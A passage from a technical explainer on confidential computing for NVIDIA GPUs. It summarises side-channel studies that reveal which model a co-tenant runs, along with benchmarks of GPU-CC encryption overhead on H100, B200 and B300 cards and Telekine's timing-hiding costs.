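| Gu, Levine and colleagues | Another MIG partition of an H100 | Which of 20 language models was running (F1 94.3%), and the exact number of tokens in one model's answers (97.4% accuracy) | Off, because no driver yet supported it together with MIG | Acknowledged the report and asked for a three-month embargo, which ended in October 2025 |
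| Kim and colleagues | Another program on the same consumer GPU | Which of 20 image-recognition networks the victim was training (F1 94.4%) | Not available on the cards tested | Acknowledged the findings, said such leaks are hard to remove without a large loss of speed, and recommended MIG or confidential mode |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Another MIG partition of a GH200, in a separate container that shares the driver | The number of tokens a language model processed, with a mean error of 4.6 | Not used; the tenants had containers, not CVMs | Acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue |

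None of these attackers recovered a prompt or a photograph. The number of tokens can still hint at the task, since a summary usually has a long input and a short output. This could matter for the clinic's notes, but it matters less for the photographs because ResNet-50 is public and always returns 1,000 scores. For other programs, the input can affect the pattern. Gu, Levine and colleagues could also tell which of a set of candidate graphs a program was processing.

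The results also depend on fairly quiet conditions. The token counts in both MIG studies assume that the model handles one request at a time. If it batches several, an attacker on the H100 might see a set of answer lengths without knowing whose they are. In the time-slicing study, the average F1 score fell to 86% when other programs ran on the GPU, and to 68% when the number of those programs differed from that in the attacker's training data. The error of 4.6 tokens was measured on only 20 prompts with one small model. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained their method for recognising language models on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 94% on a single machine and 5% for guessing among the 20 models.

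The H100 result raises doubts about NVIDIA's recommendation of MIG. MIG should stop a neighbour from measuring turns, because programs in different partitions don't take turns, but it doesn't stop a neighbour from detecting kernel launches. NVIDIA argued that the GH200 leak is coarse and that customers who distrust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. The leak is coarse, as NVIDIA says, but it still reveals which model a customer runs, so MIG doesn't provide the strong isolation it is supposed to.

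Jin, Guo and Zhang showed that information can leak even between virtual machines that share an NVIDIA GPU, through the small caches that store recent address translations.

### Giving each customer a whole GPU

These attackers must all run a program on the victim's GPU or on a partition of it. If the provider assigns the whole GPU to one CVM, other tenants can't run a program there and measure how much the victim's work slows it down. This protects against leaks through the GPU's caches, its scheduler and parts that nobody has studied yet, without requiring a separate fix for each.

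Exclusive use can leave a GPU mostly idle. Suppose the clinic sends one photograph a second and the GPU needs 10 milliseconds for each. The GPU then works 1% of the time, and no other customer can use the rest. Seven small customers who could share one card with MIG would each need their own. A company that runs a large model around the clock loses little, because it would use the whole GPU anyway.

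If its patients can wait, the clinic could rent the GPU for one hour a day and process the photographs in a batch. It could also use a service that handles many customers in a single CVM, but then it has to trust the service's software to keep each customer's data separate.

Most customers currently can't make this choice under GPU-CC. When Gu, Levine and colleagues wrote *Behind Bars*, a confidential GPU had to belong entirely to one CVM. NVIDIA's documentation also describes confidential MIG partitions, and if a provider offers those, the host can itself rent the partition next to the clinic's. Nobody has published a test of whether the kernel-launch leak persists with confidential mode on.

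The host can still watch the CPU even if the GPU isn't shared. In TDXRay, the observer is the hypervisor, which stays on the machine even if the clinic rents the whole server.

The connections between GPUs can also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) showed that programs on different GPUs in the same server can affect each other through NVLink. A sender on one GPU could pass about 70 kilobits per second to a receiver on another. The tests used P100 and V100 cards, which are older than NVIDIA's confidential mode. A cautious customer using one GPU in an eight-GPU server would still ask who uses the other seven and whether NVLink connects them to its own.

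## What the protection costs

Encrypting the traffic between CPU and GPU adds overhead for every GPU-CC customer. Hiding the timing of GPU commands adds further overhead, but nobody sells a GPU that does this, so the best figures for it come from Telekine's 2020 prototype.

The usual measure is throughput, the amount of work a machine completes per second. A 20% loss means the protected machine completes 80% as much work per second as it would without protection.

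### Encryption on Blackwell

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured GPU-CC on NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell server GPU, with Intel TDX protecting the CVM. Both work for Phala, which sells confidential computing. Large matrix multiplications ran at 0.998 of their normal speed, so the arithmetic itself costs almost nothing extra. Serving language models cost much more:

| Job on one B300 | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Change |
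|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, with requests capped at 1.19 per second | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2,357 tokens/s | 2,022 tokens/s | −14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | −24.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −27.6% |
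| Qwen2.5-3B, time to first token when restoring saved context | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

The capped server lost only 1.1% because it had time to spare between requests. Mixture-of-experts models lose the most throughput because they make more small copies between CPU and GPU at each step. In the last row, the server had moved its key-value cache (stored results from processing earlier text) to CPU memory and had to copy about a gigabyte back before answering.

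Each figure comes from a single run because Yin and Wang had limited time with the B300. The large differences are probably real, but a gap of a point or two between rows means little.

### Why copies are slow

Software for serving language models usually starts several data copies at once and keeps computing while they run. Under GPU-CC, running copies at the same time no longer makes them faster, and the CPU must wait for a copy to finish even when the copy command is supposed to return immediately. On an unprotected B300, a 32-byte copy from the GPU took 17 microseconds, or 13 when 16 streams were copying at the same time. In confidential mode, it took about 40 microseconds in both cases.

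For large copies, bandwidth from CPU to GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. Faster encryption wouldn't recover much of this. When Yin and Wang turned off the CPU's widest encryption instructions, bandwidth dropped by only 3.4%. The limit seems to be the small number of secure copy channels available to each CUDA context. Opening more contexts increased bandwidth, but creating eight took 5.2 seconds.

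Yin and Wang then profiled Qwen3.6-27B in a steady run with 128 requests at once, in which it lost 26% of its throughput. They traced nearly all of the loss to 1,138 small copies, each of which sent a short list of numbers to the GPU from newly allocated memory. Each copy took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32, and the extra time adds up to 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. They estimate the fixed setup time for a copy to the GPU at about 330 microseconds, but this is rough, since the copies in the profile took four times as long.

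vLLM, the serving program in these tests, normally copies out the results of one step while it prepares the next. On the unprotected GPU this saved about 3 milliseconds per step. In confidential mode it cost about 4, because the copies had to queue anyway. Turning the feature off raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 for the unprotected GPU at its best. With the feature off in both modes, confidential mode cost only about 1%.

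A longer patch moves the waiting to a separate CPU thread. With 512 requests at once, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on the unprotected GPU. The patched server therefore ran at 92% of normal speed, and the patch closed about half of the gap. These measurements don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the patch recovers up to 92% of the gap.

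### A second Blackwell benchmark

Asad and Grunseid's headline figure for the B200 is much lower, at 1% to 3%. They work for Confidential.ai, which also sells confidential computing. Their low figure applies to a carefully configured server, and other configurations did much worse:

| Job on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% of throughput |
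| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, patched software | Median 1.2% of throughput, worst case 6.5%, across ten prompt and answer lengths |
| A mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | About 3% of throughput |
| The same model, 256-token answers | 14.4% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10% to 13% |

A customer who installs standard software should expect results closer to the first row until the patches are in the standard releases. On eight GPUs, the overhead comes mainly from encrypting NVLink traffic, which software can't avoid. This overhead is a smaller share of the total time when answers are long, because most of the encrypted traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt.

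The two teams agree that confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, and that much of the slowdown comes from copies that no longer overlap with computation. They disagree about kernel launches. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay for every command submitted to the GPU. In one vLLM test, each step of the model made about 185 submissions, so the expected delay was 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the measured 2.3 milliseconds.

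Asad and Grunseid also built a test program that submitted 181 kernels separately at each step, and it took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the CPU submits with one command, the program took 1.04 times as long. Yin and Wang, however, found that submitting kernels separately slowed both modes equally, and they ruled it out as the cause of the slowdown in confidential mode. In their profile, each step took 8.7 milliseconds longer in confidential mode. At 12 microseconds per submission, it would take about 725 submissions per step to account for that delay.

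The two teams used different GPUs, models and software, so each explanation could be right for its own setup. Nobody has run both teams' tests on the same machine. Both teams recommend moving the blocked copies to a separate thread, so a customer can try this remedy without first resolving the disagreement.

### Earlier results from the H100

The first H100 benchmarks gave GPU-CC a reputation for barely slowing models down. In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2024) reported throughput losses of 6.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 4.6% for one with 14 billion, and about zero for one with 70 billion. Most of this team also worked for Phala. The smaller models took 18% to 19% longer to produce their first token. The 70-billion-parameter model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, so the GPU's computation took far longer than any delay in copying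 data. The delay might have been more noticeable in a faster version of the same model.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich reached a similar result in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). They measured performance losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and prompts grew.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a Google Cloud machine. These gaps are percentages of the confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%, about twice those in the early benchmarks.

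In the same tests, the first token arrived 21.8% and 27.8% later, but these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. Mistral received 10 requests per second, while the unprotected server completed at most 1.54 per second in a separate test. Requests therefore waited for minutes, and the extra delay mostly reflects a longer queue. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for a confidential server, then checking with real traffic. With protection, the larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so a test under light load can overestimate a confidential server's capacity.

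Confidential mode slows a GPU more when it swaps models than when it runs a single one. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* describes an H100 that switched between three language models of 16 to 27 gigabytes, loading each one as requests for it came in. The GPU completed 45% to 70% more requests without confidential mode, so turning the mode on cut the number completed by roughly 31% to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, about 50% of requests finished in time in confidential mode, compared with 70% without it. The loss came from loading, since a loaded model processed requests at the same rate in both modes.

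Better software can make model loading much faster. On the B300, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by copying through several contexts opened in advance. Both times are for confidential mode, so the 34-fold speedup comes from the software, not from removing the protection. At the bandwidths they measured, the encrypted link alone would add only about 4.5 seconds. Loading time matters for a provider that switches models for every customer, but is negligible for a clinic that loads ResNet-50 once a day.

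### The cost of hiding the timing

Telekine sends commands to the GPU over the internet, so its overhead includes network time as well as encryption and the fixed schedule. Hunt and colleagues trained three image-recognition networks over a simulated internet link between client and server, with a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second and a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds. They compared Telekine with an unprotected program running on the same machine as the GPU.

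Training took 1.19 times as long for ResNet, 1.10 for InceptionV3 and 1.22 for DenseNet. By adding the parts of Telekine one at a time, Hunt and colleagues showed where the extra time went. The table gives it as a percentage of the baseline:

| Network | API remoting | Encryption | Fixed schedule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 10 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| InceptionV3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| DenseNet | 13 | 3 | 6 | 22 |

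More than half of the overhead comes from running the application far from the GPU. The schedule adds only 3 to 6 points, which suggests that hiding timing could add fairly little overhead if the application ran next to the GPU. But that figure leaves out any overhead from using separate streams for copies and kernels, which Telekine needs in order to hide timing, because the remoting tests already used them.

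Training also benefited from changes to MXNet. The original program sent each colour value as a four-byte number, but Hunt and colleagues sent it as a single byte, which is enough for a whole number from 0 to 255. At normal speed, ResNet then consumes about 20 megabytes of images per second, within the schedule's limit of about 33. With four-byte values it would need 81, so training would run at less than half its normal speed however fast the GPU was.

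Removing unnecessary points where MXNet waited for the GPU raised throughput on the unprotected machine by 6% for InceptionV3, 12% for ResNet and 29% for DenseNet. Telekine's overhead increases in the same order, so frequent waiting may explain why it is highest for DenseNet.

Each wait is longer when the client is farther away. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, training took 1.62 times as long as the baseline for ResNet, 1.30 for InceptionV3 and 2.09 for DenseNet. Over a real connection between Dallas and Austin, with a 12-millisecond round trip, the figures were 1.23, 1.08 and 1.20, close to the simulated results.

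Graph algorithms on a map of US roads took 18% to 29% longer on one GPU and 38% to 41% longer on two. With two GPUs, the data they exchanged after each iteration had to pass through the client.

### The ratio of communication to computation

As with HIX, the slowdown depends mostly on how much a job computes on the data it moves. If the program can't do other work during the extra communication time, then:

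```
slowdown = 1 + added communication time / normal running time
```

Hunt and colleagues tested a program that copied 16 megabytes to the GPU, ran a kernel of adjustable length, and copied 16 megabytes back. Telekine made it take nearly eight times as long when the kernel ran for 0.14 seconds, but only 22% longer when it ran for 4.4 seconds. The schedule allows one megabyte each way every 30 milliseconds, which is enough to predict both results:

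```
copies in:       16 × 30 ms  = 0.48 s
copies out:      16 × 30 ms  = 0.48 s
added time:                    0.96 s

short kernel:    1 + 0.96 / 0.14 = 7.9
long kernel:     1 + 0.96 / 4.4  = 1.22
```

The results for ResNet inference follow the same pattern. Here the baseline is an unprotected GPU server that the client reaches over the network:

| Images in the batch | Unprotected | Telekine | Ratio | Added time |
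|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 273 ms | 13.7 | 253 ms |
| 8 | 42 ms | 270 ms | 6.4 | 228 ms |
| 64 | 233 ms | 389 ms | 1.67 | 156 ms |
| 256 | 988 ms | 1,195 ms | 1.21 | 207 ms |

The ratio of Telekine's response time to the unprotected server's falls from 13.7 to 1.21, but the added time stays between about 150 and 250 milliseconds. When a doctor at the clinic photographs a mole, the unprotected server replies in 20 milliseconds and Telekine in 273, so the doctor waits about a quarter of a second despite the high ratio. Telekine would suit a language model less well if the client had to handle every token before the GPU could start on the next. With 250 milliseconds added per token, a 200-token answer would take an extra 50 seconds.

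If the clinic has 256 photographs to process overnight, sending them one at a time and waiting for each answer would take 70 seconds with Telekine. Sending them in one batch avoids most of the slowdown, taking 1.2 seconds, or 4.7 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 3.9 milliseconds on the unprotected server.

Batching can also lower GPU-CC's relative overhead, because a fixed delay is a smaller share of a longer step. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test with eight requests at once, confidential mode added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, or about 50%. If a larger batch stretched the step to 15 milliseconds, the same delay would add about 15%.

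This works only for delays that don't grow with the batch, and the time to copy the photographs does grow. At four bytes per value, 256 photographs take up 154 megabytes, which would take about 14 milliseconds to copy at the B300's bandwidth in confidential mode, compared with 3 outside it. Sending one byte per value, as Hunt and colleagues did, would reduce the 14 milliseconds to about 3.4.

### Why the two costs can't be added

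Adding GPU-CC's 15% loss to Telekine's 20% to get 35% would count encryption twice, because both figures include it. Telekine's figures also include the overhead of an internet connection, which a program in a CVM beside the GPU doesn't need. GPU-CC's figure leaves out the overhead of an oblivious tokenizer or any other protection for steps on the CPU.

Ranking the systems by these figures makes no sense either. GPU-CC's figures come from language models running on real confidential hardware, while Telekine's come from image networks and graph algorithms running on a prototype without a GPU TEE. The systems also protect different things, so a lower figure for GPU-CC doesn't make it the better choice for a customer who needs to hide timing.

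Telekine's percentages are also out of date, because GPUs have become much faster. If a new GPU finished the 4.4-second computation in 0.44 seconds, the same schedule would still add 0.96 seconds, and the slowdown would rise from a factor of 1.22 to 3.2. Yin and Wang saw this effect with encryption, where a workload that lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell card, lost about 26% on the B300. A faster network would allow a faster schedule, but the distance to the data centre would still set a minimum delay.

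Nobody appears to have published a data-oblivious command stream for a commercial GPU TEE, so its overhead on an H100 or a Blackwell GPU is unknown. Gu and colleagues recommended constant-time handling for one kind of control message but did not build it. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA restricts some timers in confidential mode to prevent timing side channels. This limits what software can measure on the GPU but doesn't stop the host from timing messages outside it.

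CUDA graphs might hide some timing as a side effect. If the CPU submits a whole step with one command instead of 181, the host has fewer launches to time. The host could still see the number of steps and when each one starts and ends. No one seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to do, since Asad and Grunseid already recommend graphs for speed.
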